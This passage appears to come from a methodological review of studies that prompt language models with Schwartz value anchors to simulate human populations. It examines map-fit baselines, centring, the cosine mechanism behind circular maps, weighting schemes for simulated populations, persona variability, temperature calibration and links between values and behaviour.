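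Langeheine's cut-offs overturned some published conclusions. One study had compared how nine management skills were related in four groups of people. The maps for three of the groups correlated with a shared map at between 0.66 and 0.77, which was within the range for random data. The chance level was especially high because the shared map was an average of the four groups' maps. The human map in the value studies comes from separate data, so it does not raise the chance level in this way.

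Langeheine himself calls beating random maps a "rather weak hypothesis". A fairer baseline keeps the model's map and shuffles the value names among its points, which preserves the shape and tests only the order. A round shape alone is poor evidence because MDS can produce one from correlations with no meaningful pattern. For nineteen evenly spaced values, shuffling gives an average mismatch of about 0.92, close to the figure for random points. The anchor results would easily pass this test too.

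It is harder to say how good a score could be. One clue comes from *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016), which mapped the ten values of 69 students in Britain with two variants of a related method. The two maps correlated at 0.964 after alignment. That is a mismatch of 0.07 between two analyses of the same people's answers, so the best anchor scores of 0.10 leave little room for improvement. A better reference point would come from drawing 300 people at random from the public human data and comparing their map with the map for everyone. A model's 0.10 would be less impressive if such samples typically scored 0.03 than if they scored 0.10.

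Researchers also need to choose the index of agreement carefully. Another popular index, the congruence coefficient, compares the distances between points on the two maps instead of their coordinates. Borg and Mair found that it stayed at about 0.81 even when one map was pure noise, whereas the correlation of coordinates fell almost to zero. When they mixed a map with an equal amount of noise, the congruence coefficient was 0.89 and the correlation was 0.71. By the same comparison, the anchor maps resemble the human map with a quarter to a third noise mixed in.

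A single score also doesn't show where a map goes wrong. On a circle of nineteen evenly spaced values, swapping two neighbours adds only about 0.01 to the mismatch, but moving one value to the opposite side gives a mismatch of about 0.19. Llama 3.1 8B's anchor score of 0.18 could therefore reflect small errors everywhere or one serious error. Zheng and colleagues used a similar Procrustes measure on rankings of moral statements and found poor agreement in particular regions of the value circle despite good overall scores. They also treated the score as undefined for models whose answers barely varied between runs. Applying the same rule to the bare questionnaire at temperature 0 might remove more than the one result that Rozen and colleagues had to leave out.

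### What centring does to the correlations

Borg and Bardi examined how centring affects the results in six samples of people, ranging from 69 students to 54,673 adults in 29 European countries. Before centring, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive, because some people rate all the values highly. A person's average rating correlated at 0.98 or more with the first principal component, the combination of the ten scores that captures the most variation. Centring therefore in effect removes that component.

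The value circle appeared with or without centring, but centring made it rounder. When Borg and Bardi forced the points onto a perfect circle, the stress was lower for centred scores in every sample. In the European sample, it was 0.045 with centring and 0.101 without. The order of the values is therefore better evidence than the roundness of the map, which depends partly on how researchers prepare the data. Schwartz recommends centring for most purposes but has advised using uncentred scores for MDS.

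Rozen and colleagues describe centring when they explain their rankings but not when they explain their maps, and the formulas of Yehudai and colleagues contain no centring step. This probably matters little for the maps, because centring tends to lower all the correlations together, which hardly changes a map based on their order. It matters more for individual correlations. In the European sample, the correlation between valuing tradition and reporting good health was −0.10 with raw scores and −0.22 with centred ones. Anyone comparing a model's correlations with published human figures needs to know whether each set was calculated from raw or centred scores.

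### One run and many runs

Rozen and colleagues ask whether a model behaves like a single coherent person within one conversation. Their test bears on this because a correlation between power and universalism depends on both scores coming from the same run. Shuffling the scores so that each run combined one simulated person's power score with another's universalism score would remove the correlation and make the map meaningless.

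But a correlation describes a tendency across many runs, and individual runs can depart from it widely. If three quarters of the variation in every value score were random noise, the correlations would shrink to a quarter of their size but keep their order. With enough runs, an ordinal map would look the same, yet most individual questionnaires would be incoherent. Correlations also ignore how much respondents differ. A population of near-identical people could match the human map if their tiny differences followed the right pattern, which may be how a list of surnames produced a mismatch of only 0.12 in Gemma 2 9B.

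Psychologists faced the same gap in research on people. For decades the evidence for the circle came from correlations across respondents, although the theory explains it by the conflicts that each individual experiences. Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, therefore tested for the circle within individuals, in five samples. They used unfolding, a method that places people and values on the same map, with each person close to the values they rate highly. A circle found by unfolding implies a circle in the correlations across people, but not the reverse. Researchers could apply unfolding to questionnaires completed by a model and see how well each run fits. A simpler check is whether the answers to the three items for the same value are similar within a run.

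The anchor experiment also has less variety than one would expect from 300 runs. Each of the nineteen anchors gets about sixteen runs, which should be nearly identical at a temperature of 0. The map then rests on roughly nineteen distinct respondents, each invented to care most about a different value. According to Rozen and colleagues, an anchor raises the scores of neighbouring values and lowers those of distant ones, so much of the pattern comes from differences between the nineteen prompts.

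Two further analyses would show how much the prompts themselves contribute to the correlations. One would exclude, for each pair of values, the runs in which the prompt emphasised either value, so that no correlation depended on a direct instruction. The other would calculate correlations only among runs with the same anchor, at a temperature high enough for the runs to differ. Among people who all put benevolence first, some care more about excitement and others about security, and a convincing simulation would also reproduce those differences.

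## Why emphasising one value changes the others

A Value Anchor mentions only one value but changes a model's answers about the other eighteen too. Rozen and colleagues looked for a pattern in these changes that would explain why their anchored runs produced a circular map.

### The anchored score curve

Value-Prompting lists the nineteen values in their order round the circle, so that the last is next to the first, and shifts each set of answers until the emphasised value is at position zero. Position 1 then means "the next value round the circle" in every run, whether the emphasised value was stimulation or humility. Averaging the shifted scores over all runs gives the anchored score curve, which shows the mean score at each distance from the emphasised value.

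The emphasised value scores highest, its neighbours score almost as high, and values on the far side of the circle score lowest. A sine wave drawn over the plot fits the curves closely, although the paper gives no amplitude or measure of fit. Gemma 2 9B is the exception, as its curve differs from those of the other five models.

Because the curve combines all nineteen anchors, a model's general preferences cancel out. For example, GPT-4 rates power–dominance about two points below its average across the anchored runs, which would cause a dip in any single anchor's curve. In the combined curve, every value appears once at every distance, so power–dominance's low rating lowers all positions equally.

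Averaging also hides differences between anchors. The curve would look the same if the benevolence anchor moved other values a great deal and the power anchor hardly moved them. Averaging can even make a crude pattern look smooth. For example, a model might distinguish only the four higher-order groups, giving +1 to every value in the anchor's group, −1 to every value in the opposite group and 0 to the rest. With three values in each group, the averaged curve would fall in a straight line from +1 to −1 and have a correlation of 0.99 with a cosine.

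The maps show more clearly how finely a model separates the values. A model that distinguished only the four groups would produce four clumps of points. Its mismatch with the correct map would be about 0.2 on an evenly spaced circle. With anchors, Gemini, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 9B had clearly smaller mismatches than that, but GPT-4 did not.

### From a curve to a circle

A cosine-shaped response to anchors is enough to produce a circular map. Let θᵢ be the angle of value *i* on the circle and θₐ the angle of the anchor in a given run. The score for value *i* is then

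*v*ᵢ = *A* cos(θᵢ − θₐ) + *e*ᵢ

where *A* is the strength of the anchor's effect and *e*ᵢ is random noise with variance σ², independent for each value. Each value also has its own baseline, but adding a constant to a score does not affect its correlations, so the formula leaves it out.

If the anchors are evenly spread, the cosine averages zero over the runs and its square averages one half. The variance of each score is therefore *A*²/2 + σ². For two different values, the product of the cosines is

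cos(θᵢ − θₐ) cos(θⱼ − θₐ) = ½[cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + cos(θᵢ + θⱼ − 2θₐ)]

The last term averages zero over the anchors, which leaves a covariance of (*A*²/2) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ). Dividing by the variance gives the correlation:

*r*ᵢⱼ = (*A*²/2) cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) / (*A*²/2 + σ²)

For ten evenly spaced values with *A* = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the correlation is two thirds of the cosine of the angle between the values.

| Steps apart on the circle | Angle | Correlation |
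|---|---|---|
| 1 (neighbours) | 36° | 0.54 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.21 |
| 3 | 108° | −0.21 |
| 4 | 144° | −0.54 |
| 5 (opposites) | 180° | −0.67 |

Multidimensional scaling would place these ten values on a circle in the order the theory predicts.

The formula does not link one value to another within a single prompt. If the anchor stays the same, the cosine term is constant and only the noise varies, so every pair of values has a correlation of zero. The pooled runs therefore form a perfect circle even though the runs from any one prompt have no structure. Pooled runs could form a circle even if the correlations within each prompt contradicted it. If neighbouring values correlated at −0.4 among runs with the same anchor, their pooled correlation would still be about 0.41.

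Human data also mix people with different priorities, so a mixture is not a flaw in itself. But Rozen and colleagues chose their mixture, spreading the anchors around the whole circle. If they had used only anchors for power and universalism, the same formula would have produced a map stretched along one line. A circle from pooled runs is therefore good evidence that the model responds to each anchor in an orderly way, but not that it can portray varied people who share the same top value.

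Gemma 2 9B had the odd curve but one of the best maps. This may be because a good map does not require an exact cosine curve. Any curve round the circle is a sum of waves with one peak, two peaks and so on, and each wave contributes to the correlations in proportion to its squared amplitude. A moderately strong one-peaked wave can therefore outweigh several smaller irregularities. Alternatively, some of the structure in this model's answers may not depend on anchors, since the model also matched the human map well when the prompt gave only a name.

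### How values move together in people

*Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment on people that closely resembles anchoring. Students at Cardiff University first ranked 16 values. Most of them then saw an invented ranking, presented as their university's average, in which one higher-order group of values took the top four places, and explained in writing why students might favour those values. A control group did a memory exercise instead. All the students then ranked 16 other values. The table shows the average number of places each group of values rose or fell, for the 166 students in the analysis.

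| Group promoted | Self-transcendence | Openness to change | Self-enhancement | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +2.34 | −0.13 | −2.60 | +0.38 |
| Openness to change | −0.30 | +2.40 | −0.49 | −1.76 |
| Self-enhancement | −2.49 | +0.12 | +2.33 | −0.31 |
| Conservation | +0.21 | −2.17 | −0.59 | +2.74 |
| None (control) | −0.06 | +0.18 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

Averaged over the four experimental conditions, the promoted group rose by 2.45 places, the opposite group fell by 2.26, and the two groups in between fell by only 0.14. These changes are roughly proportional to a cosine at 0°, 180° and 90°, so the table is a coarse anchored score curve for people. In a ranking, some values must fall when others rise, but that doesn't explain why almost all of the fall was in the opposite group. The invented rankings don't explain it either, because they placed the opposite group about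 as low as the unrelated ones.

Maio and colleagues also tested priming, which means bringing an idea to mind without asking anyone to adopt it. Compared with a control group, students who had memorised and sorted words about achievement found more words in a puzzle and volunteered less time to help the researcher. Students given words about benevolence volunteered more time and did slightly worse at the puzzle, though the second effect was only marginally significant. In two other experiments, students primed with security differed from students primed with self-direction, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. Psychologists have since failed to replicate many priming effects on behaviour, so these results call for more caution than those of the ranking experiment.

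Values also change together over months of ordinary life, outside experiments. In *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change*, Bardi, Lee and colleagues (2009) measured people's values twice and mapped the changes in their scores. Among 811 school pupils in Germany and neighbouring countries, tested nine months apart, the changes formed the expected circle with two small errors: achievement and power had swapped places, as had universalism and benevolence.

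The fit was looser in two smaller samples of British students. Over a year, changes in achievement had no clear place on the circle. Over three months, stimulation moved away from its neighbour hedonism, and changes in the two correlated at −0.26. Bardi and colleagues also measured how much a map's error, called stress, increased when they forced the map to keep the four higher-order groups separate. Stress rose only from 0.068 to 0.074 for the pupils, but from 0.15 to 0.23 for the students tested after three months.

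Bardi and colleagues' explanation cannot apply directly to a model reading a prompt. Their example is an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable. If conformity and self-direction have both become more important to the employee, every such request causes an inner conflict, and after enough of these conflicts one of the values becomes less important. *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change*, by Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, reports evidence from children and adolescents that fits this account. But a model answers the questionnaire seconds after reading the anchor and has no such experiences in between. Of the five causes of value change listed in *The dual route to value change* (2011), a value prompt looks more like priming or identification with another person than like the gradual maintenance of consistency. People and models can therefore show the same pattern for different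 reasons.

### Imitated people, similar meanings or a memorised theory

Models may show this pattern because they have learned which values tend to occur together in people. Novels, interviews and online arguments contain many people with compatible goals, so a model told to answer as someone ambitious can also give answers that place less importance on humility. Rozen and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and suggest that models learned value profiles either from their original training text or from later training on human feedback.

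Rozen and colleagues also point out that earlier studies of value words in newspapers and social media did not find the relations that the theory predicts. A person who holds two conflicting values feels the strain, but an article can present both sides of a dilemma without resolving it. They suggest that those studies missed the pattern by mostly counting words, whereas a language model takes the context into account.

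A simpler explanation is that questionnaire items about neighbouring values have similar meanings. According to the semantic theory of survey response, correlations between people's answers may largely reflect how close the questions are in meaning, and reveal little about the respondents. Pakizeh, Gebauer and Maio (2007) suggest in *Basic human values* that people taking a values survey might consult their own motives only for the first few items, then rate later ones by how their meanings relate to those already rated. A model could likewise rate items by how their meanings relate to an anchor, without representing a person at all.

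Pakizeh and colleagues tested the idea by timing people's answers. Students rated one value and then immediately another. They rated the second value faster when the two were close together or opposite each other on the circle than when they were unrelated. This suggests that opposites are linked in memory, as a conflict between motives would require. In a further experiment, 48 students also rated how closely the two values in each pair were related in meaning. Closer meanings sped up answers, but the effect of position on the circle remained almost as strong after the researchers controlled for meaning.

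That result counts against a purely semantic account of people's values, but the question remains open for models. Researchers could run a similar test on a model by using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, to measure how close each anchor is in meaning to each questionnaire item. If distance on the circle still predicted the scores after they controlled for this closeness, similar meanings could not be the whole explanation.

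Models' mistakes in recognising values give some support to the semantic account. In the test by Chetvergov and colleagues, neighbouring values made up about half the wrong answers, roughly twice the share expected if each model's errors had been shuffled at random. Opposite values made up 6.4%, compared with an expected 10.8%. So models that were given only the names of the values already treated neighbours as similar and opposites as distinct.

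However, the mistakes were lopsided, and not only between universalism and benevolence. Models labelled 13.7% of the tradition texts as conformity but only 2.3% of the conformity texts as tradition. If the same confusion affects prompting, a tradition anchor should raise conformity more than a conformity anchor raises tradition. A table of each anchor's effect on each value would show this difference, unlike a correlation, which is the same in both directions, or the anchored score curve, which averages over all the values.

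Similar meanings also explain the effect on neighbouring values better than the effect on opposite ones. Bardi and colleagues note that opposite values are not antonyms. "Freedom" and "obedient" are on opposite sides of the circle, but their definitions don't prevent a person from wanting both. A model needs some information about how people behave, or about what psychologists have written, to predict that someone devoted to one will care less for the other.

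The last possibility is that models recognise Schwartz's theory and answer as it predicts. The best test is to look at where people depart from the theory. Bardi and colleagues mention that only one of the 40 samples in Schwartz's 1992 study matched the ideal order perfectly. A model following the theory should match the textbook diagram better than human samples do, whereas one that had learned from people should reproduce some of their common departures, such as the swapping of universalism and benevolence.

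The scale from which Rozen and colleagues took their anchors has a twentieth item, caring for the welfare of animals, that could serve as another test. This item is not among the nineteen values, so it has no position on the circle in the memorised theory, but a model imitating an animal lover should still produce a sensible profile.

### Personas in a model before instruction training

*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is relevant to when models acquire this ability. The researchers wrote 36 scenarios in which two opposing values conflict. In one, a country plans a dam that would give it control of a region's water but devastate ecosystems downstream. The model gave advice three times: with no role, as someone who favours one value (here, a strategist seeking state power), and as someone who favours the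 other (an environmentalist). GPT-4o then scored how strongly each answer expressed the two values.

If personas work as intended, a value should score highest when the persona supports it, lower with no persona, and lowest when the persona supports its rival. Across ten instruction-tuned models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, this order held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. The gap in scores between supporting and opposing personas averaged 2.46 points on a six-point scale, ranging from 1.58 for security to 3.20 for power.

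Zhang and colleagues then compared the base checkpoint of Qwen2.5-32B, which had only been trained to predict text, with a version that had also been trained to follow instructions. Both showed the expected order, which suggests that instruction training is not necessary for it.

The evidence is exploratory, comes from one pair of models, and does not cover the whole circle. The judge scored only the two values in each conflict, and the scenarios made those values compete. An adviser who argues for the dam has to argue against the wetlands, whereas someone filling in a questionnaire can rate both values highly. The result also does not favour any one explanation, because the base model's training text would have included descriptions of people, ordinary word meanings and probably Schwartz's theory.

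Instruction training changed which values the model favoured. When the scenarios demanded an immediate, binding choice, power rose by 2.97 points relative to the other values in the base model, and universalism fell by 1.87. In the instruction-tuned version, power rose by only 0.77 and universalism barely moved.

The same study suggests that values next to each other on the circle do not always move together in models. Without any persona, the ten instruction-tuned models gave tradition less weight under pressure (−0.54 on average) and its neighbour conformity more (+0.33). When the models went from rating questionnaire portraits to advising on concrete conflicts, tradition rose by 0.78 and conformity fell by 0.99, while benevolence rose and its neighbour universalism fell. Some of this may come from the scenarios, because different stories tested tradition and conformity. But the results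 fit better with a circular pattern that depends on the prompt describing a person than with a fixed link between values inside the model, since a fixed link should move neighbours in the same direction whenever the context changes.

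## Building a simulated population from value prompts

A single value prompt cannot represent a population, because its runs all portray people with the same top priority. Researchers therefore pool runs from different prompts and must decide how many to include from each.

Rozen and colleagues gave each of their nineteen anchors about the same number of runs. Yehudai and colleagues compared five ways of mixing runs from their ten value prompts. Some of these methods used data on how common each priority is among people.

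### Five sets of weights

Let *M*ᵥ stand for the model's answers under the prompt for value *v*, and *M*₀ for its answers without a prompt. The simulated population is the mixture

Σᵥ *w*ᵥ*M*ᵥ + *w*₀*M*₀

where the weights add up to 1. A weight of 0.2 for benevolence means that one simulated respondent in five answers under the benevolence prompt.

Three of the schemes start from human data. In the table, *p*ᵥ is the share of people whose dominant value is *v*, and *p*₀ is the share with no dominant value, which Yehudai and colleagues put at about 53%. The last two columns show the weight of a value dominant in 10% of people and of one dominant in 1%.

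| Scheme | Weight of each value prompt | Weight of unprompted runs | Value dominant in 10% | Value dominant in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/10 | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Normalised | *p*ᵥ/(1 − *p*₀) | 0 | 21.3% | 2.1% |
| Even | *p*ᵥ + *p*₀/10 | 0 | 15.3% | 6.3% |
| Unprompted share | *p*ᵥ | *p*₀ | 10% | 1% |
| Model-specific | *s*ᵥ/Σ*s* | 0 | depends on the model | depends on the model |

The normalised scheme drops the undecided 53% and divides each remaining share by 0.47, so a share of 10% becomes 21.3%. The even scheme divides the 53% equally among the ten values, adding 5.3 percentage points to each. The unprompted-share scheme keeps the 10% unchanged and uses the model without a prompt to represent everyone who has no dominant value.

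The model-specific scheme gives more weight to prompts under which the model already resembles people. For each prompt, Yehudai and colleagues correlate the ten value scores with one another across runs, then correlate the entries of the resulting table with those of the human table to get *s*ᵥ. If *s*ᵥ is 0.6 for the benevolence prompt and 0.3 for the power prompt, benevolence supplies twice as many runs. The human correlations are used both to help set these weights and to judge the population, which gives the scheme an advantage over the uniform one. The formula fails if any *s*ᵥ is negative, since a population cannot contain a negative number of runs.

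The ten values of *s*ᵥ also test whether simulated people who share a top value differ from one another the way real people do.

### Where the human shares come from

The human data come from *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke, 2020). They used answers to a 21-item version of the PVQ from 92,415 people in 30 countries, collected for the European Social Survey in 2012 and 2014. For each of the ten values, they wrote down an ideal ranking with that value first, its neighbours next and its opposites last. They then correlated each person's centred scores with the ten rankings and assigned the person to the best match, or to an unclassified group if the best correlation was below 0.50.

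The 53% figure is too high for Europe as a whole. Witte and colleagues could not classify about 30% of people, and 53.0% appears in their results only for Hungary in 2014. If the figure were 30%, a value dominant in 10% of people would have a weight of 14.3% in the normalised scheme and 13% in the even one. Unprompted runs would make up less than a third of the population instead of more than half.

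"No dominant value" is also a loose description of the unclassified group. These people's priorities do not follow the circle. Witte and colleagues suggest that some of them may give similar importance to values that ought to conflict, such as universalism and power. An unprompted model is a doubtful substitute for this group, because its members presumably depart from the circle in many different ways, while the model's answers often barely change from run to run.

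The shares also vary greatly between countries. Universalism was the best match for 32.0% of people in Finland in 2014 and for 2.0% in Lithuania. Conformity was the most common type in Bulgaria, at 22.5%. A simulated population therefore needs weights from the country it is meant to represent.

Power types made up at most 1.9% of any country, and achievement types at most 2.9%. Yehudai and colleagues drew samples of 500 runs, so under the unprompted-share scheme, a 1% share of power types means about five runs with the power prompt.

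The scarcity of runs that emphasise power distorts the map less than one might expect. Under the cosine formula for anchored scores, a universalism prompt lowers power scores as it raises universalism scores, so power scores vary even with almost no power prompts. With Hungary's normalised shares and no noise, the spread of the pooled scores is only about 15% greater along the diameter where it is largest than along the one where it is smallest. A model that responds regularly to every prompt should produce nearly the same map under any of the schemes.

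### Results for seven models

Yehudai and colleagues tested the mixtures on Flan-T5-XXL, Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters), GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion) and Qwen3-235B. They scored each map by its similarity to a human one, with 100 as a perfect match. Uniform weights averaged 79.4 across the seven models, and the unprompted-share scheme averaged 82.8. The unprompted-share scheme scored best on every model except Mixtral, which did best with normalised weights. Larger models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

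Both averages are far above the score of about 20 that random maps of ten values would get, so even the simplest mixture gives most values roughly the right neighbours. Swapping two neighbours on an evenly spaced circle of ten values lowers the score by about 7.5 points. The average gain of 3.4 points is small, less than half of what correcting one such swap would add.

Yehudai and colleagues conclude that information about human value distributions improves the simulation. The results support a narrower claim, because the best-scoring scheme differs from uniform weights both in using human shares and in adding unprompted runs. The normalised and even schemes use the same human shares without the unprompted runs, and they scored lower in six models. The unprompted runs may therefore account for most of the gain. Uniform weights also did slightly better than the unprompted-share scheme on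 the behaviour questionnaires, which counts against a general benefit from human shares.

Unprompted runs can improve a map without making any simulated person more realistic. Suppose their average score for value *i* differs from the average of the prompted runs by *d*ᵢ. Mixing the two groups adds

*w*₀(1 − *w*₀)*d*ᵢ*d*ⱼ

to the covariance of values *i* and *j*. If unprompted runs score one point higher on universalism and one point lower on power, a weight of 0.53 adds 0.53 × 0.47 × (−1), or about −0.25. The two values now correlate more negatively, as they do in people, but only because the population contains two blocks of runs with different averages. If the averages were the same, the unprompted runs would just dilute the correlations. A population with 53% unprompted runs and the rest divided equally among the ten prompts would separate this effect from that of the human shares.

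The significance test adds little. Yehudai and colleagues resampled the answers 100 times and tested whether the average agreement with human data differed from zero. This standard is too easy for maps, because even random maps score above zero. More resampling would also make the *p*-value smaller without adding evidence.

The appendix to the May 2026 version also lists no human sample for the structure of values, though it lists samples for charitable giving, the charity game, prosocial behaviour, everyday behaviour and personality traits. The formula for the model-specific weights requires a table of correlations from human data, so Yehudai and colleagues must have had one. Its source matters because human maps differ between samples. A map from a few hundred students would be a noisier target than one from the 49 groups of Schwartz and Cieciuch, and two such maps might agree with each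 other little better than a model agrees with either.

### The right correlations with too little variation

Correlations don't depend on how much respondents differ, so a simulated population can get a high similarity score even if it lacks variety. Suppose the difference between each run's scores and the population average shrank to 40% of its original size. The covariance of any two values would fall to 16% of its original size, and so would the product of their standard deviations, so the correlation and the map would stay the same.

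*Beyond Averages* (2026) reports this combination in simulated shopping decisions. Several models reproduced the relative appeal of different brands and promotions, correlating above 0.85 with the human pattern, but their answers clustered around the typical response for each condition. No model matched the human distribution of purchase quantities as well as a baseline that ignored the conditions.

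Demographic personas show the same lack of variety. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of American survey respondents. Among simulated members of the same party, the standard deviation of answers was 83–91% of the human figure for Qwen3.8-27B, 56–63% for Gemma-4-26B and 41% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Opinions on unrelated issues were also 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as in people, with the simulated voters following the party line on almost everything.

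Value prompts could produce a similar caricature, based on the emphasised value instead of the party. Researchers could check this by comparing the variation in scores between prompts with the variation within them. Witte and colleagues' classification would provide the human comparison, since it sorts real people by the same ten values.

A simulated person's answers can also vary too little from question to question. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had completed 68 questions about their work. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers averaged 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees. This figure does not measure disagreement between people, but a similarly narrow spread on a values questionnaire would put each simulated person's highest and lowest priorities too close together.

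Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė also tested a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents without a language model, using the distribution of answers to each question and the correlations between questions. The copula scored 0.82 on a combined measure of resemblance to human data, the best language model scored 0.81, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. The copula needs human answers to the questions it simulates, so it cannot replace value-prompting for new questions. Where such answers exist, a simulated population ought to beat this baseline.

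### Noise within a person and differences between people

The easiest way to get more varied answers is to raise the temperature, but this makes each simulated person less consistent. Real respondents mostly give the same answer when someone asks them twice. Bang and colleagues therefore measure reliability, the expected correlation between two independent answers from the same persona:

reliability = *B*/(*B* + *W*)

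Here *B* is the variance between the personas' average answers, and *W* is the average variance of one persona's answers to the same question. A higher temperature mainly increases *W*.

Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and fictional life stories. With Qwen, these methods brought the correlations between issues closer to human levels, but the simulated respondents' answers were only 33–59% as reliable as those of people questioned ten days apart. The simulated respondents switched sides on an issue in 14.9–18.1% of cases, compared with 8.1% for people. When the researchers adjusted the answers to be as consistent as human ones, the correlations became too strong again, which showed that much of the apparent improvement had come from random answering.

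The researchers instead gave each persona lasting differences, including a level of interest in politics, priorities for six of Schwartz's values, and specific departures from the party line, such as being more conservative than fellow Democrats on climate policy. They also sharpened the answer probabilities to reduce random changes. With Qwen, reliability rose to 95% of the human level, and personas changed sides in 7.4% of cases.

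The value priorities contributed little to this result. Without them, the error in the correlations rose from 1.68 to 1.78 for Qwen but fell from 1.84 to 1.74 for Gemma. Removing the departures from the party line raised the errors more, to 1.85 for Qwen and 2.36 for Gemma. The priorities may have contributed little because Bang and colleagues drew each value's importance independently. Their population contained as many people devoted to both tradition and self-direction as people devoted to tradition and security, although the first combination is much rarer under the circle model of values. Drawing whole profiles from survey respondents would preserve the links between values found in real people.

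### Widening answers without moving their average

Raising the temperature causes another problem: it shifts the average answer. If *p*(*k*) is the probability of answer *k*, a temperature of *T* changes it to

*p*ₜ(*k*) = *p*(*k*)^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*(*j*)^(1/*T*)

At temperatures above 1, the probabilities become more equal, and an average near one end of the scale usually moves towards the middle. A population could then look less benevolent only because its answers had become more random.

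Mean-preserving calibration corrects the drift. It multiplies each flattened probability by a factor that rises or falls steadily along the scale:

*q*(*k*) = *p*ₜ(*k*)*e*^(λ*k*) / Σⱼ *p*ₜ(*j*)*e*^(λ*j*)

The number λ is chosen so that *q* has the same average as the original distribution. A positive λ moves probability towards higher answers and a negative λ towards lower ones. Measured by relative entropy, *q* is closer to the flattened distribution than any other distribution with the original average.

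Take a question with four possible answers and a model that strongly favours 3:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.700 | 0.150 | 2.95 | 0.45 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.127 | 0.179 | 0.474 | 0.220 | 2.79 | 0.86 |
| Temperature 2, λ = 0.20 | 0.087 | 0.151 | 0.487 | 0.275 | 2.95 | 0.77 |

Temperature alone nearly doubles the variance but lowers the average by 0.16. The calibrated version restores the average and keeps most of the extra variance. A researcher still needs to choose *T* using some evidence of how varied human answers are. The method also cannot create an answer that the model never gives, because a probability of zero stays zero at any temperature.

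Calibrating each persona separately adds variation only within personas. Suppose the personas' averages have a variance of 0.40 and each persona's answers have the variances in the table. Calibration then raises the total variance from 0.85 to 1.17, so reliability, the share of the total variance that lies between personas, falls from 0.47 to 0.34. Suppose also that the personas' averages on two such questions have a covariance of 0.30, and that each persona's answers to the two questions are otherwise independent. The correlation between the two questions then falls from 0.35 to 0.26.

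Mean-preserving calibration therefore suits estimates of how many people would choose each answer to a single question. For studies that follow simulated individuals across several questions, the extra variety has to come from the personas, for example from combining several values in one prompt or varying how strongly each person holds them.

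## Whether value prompts change behaviour as well as questionnaire answers

A researcher who simulates a person devoted to power usually wants to know what that person would do, and PVQ ratings are only indirect evidence of that. Yehudai and colleagues therefore gave value-prompted models several further tests. The first used the yes/no statements about politics, religion, ethics and personality from a 2023 collection by Perez and colleagues. For each behaviour, such as an interest in sport, the collection has statements that a person with that interest would accept or reject. The models answered 50 statements per behaviour under each of the ten value prompts, and their score was the percentage of answers that fitted the behaviour.

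The scores differed sharply between prompts. Models agreed more with conservative political views under the conservation and self-enhancement prompts than under the openness-to-change and self-transcendence prompts, and research on people has found the same division. But the test includes no human scores for comparison, and a model's statement that it enjoys following sports teams is still a self-description, like its questionnaire answers.

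### Five instruments and their human benchmarks

Yehudai and colleagues used five published instruments to compare the models directly with people. The last two columns show how closely the models' results agreed with human results, averaged over seven models, where 100 is perfect agreement. "Human-informed" is the mixture in which unprompted runs represent people with no dominant value.

| Instrument | What the respondent does | Human sample | Human-informed weights | Uniform weights |
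|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Keeps 15 shekels or gives them away | 46 business students in Israel | 77.7 | 81.8 |
| Donation causes | Rates the likelihood of giving to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 donors in Australia and the US | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| Prosocialness scale | Says how often 16 statements about helping and sharing are true | 585 young adults in Italy | 39.1 | 42.2 |
| Everyday behaviour | Reports how often they did 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | 72.5 | 72.2 |
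| Big Five Inventory-2 | Rates 60 descriptions of their personality | 246 psychology students in Israel | 64.4 | 64.1 |

The charity game is the closest of the five to a real decision. Two players each start with 15 shekels. When a player gives the money away, the partner receives 15 shekels and a charity receives another 15. If both players give, each ends up with 15 and charities gain 30. If only one gives, the other ends up with 30.

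The comparison with people starts from value–behaviour correlations. For every value *j* and behaviour *k*, Yehudai and colleagues calculated the correlation *M*ⱼₖ across the simulated population and took the corresponding human figure *H*ⱼₖ from published studies. The behaviour similarity score is the correlation between the two tables of figures:

*S*_B = Σ(*H*ⱼₖ − *H̄*)(*M*ⱼₖ − *M̄*) / √[Σ(*H*ⱼₖ − *H̄*)² · Σ(*M*ⱼₖ − *M̄*)²]

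where *H̄* and *M̄* are the averages of each table.

*S*_B measures the pattern of links between values and behaviour but not their strength. Suppose that, among people, helping others correlates at 0.3 with benevolence, 0 with security and −0.3 with power. A model with correlations of 0.9, 0 and −0.9 gets a perfect score, although it makes values look three times as influential as they are. Prompts that describe someone with one overriding value could easily cause this exaggeration. Estimating how much a value matters therefore requires the correlations themselves as well as *S*_B.

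For an instrument with a single result, such as the prosocialness scale, if the human and model correlations both rise and fall around the circle like a cosine, *S*_B is the cosine of the angle between their peaks. An *S*_B of 0.777 then corresponds to an angle of 39°, or about one step on a circle of ten values, and 0.391 to 67°, or nearly two steps.

Value-prompted models reproduce the links between values and behaviour much less accurately than the links among values. The behaviour scores averaged 59.8, compared with 82.8 for the value maps under the same population weights. The gap is larger than these averages suggest, because the map scores are squared correlations and the behaviour scores are plain correlations. Squaring the behaviour average gives about 36.

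### What the scores can support

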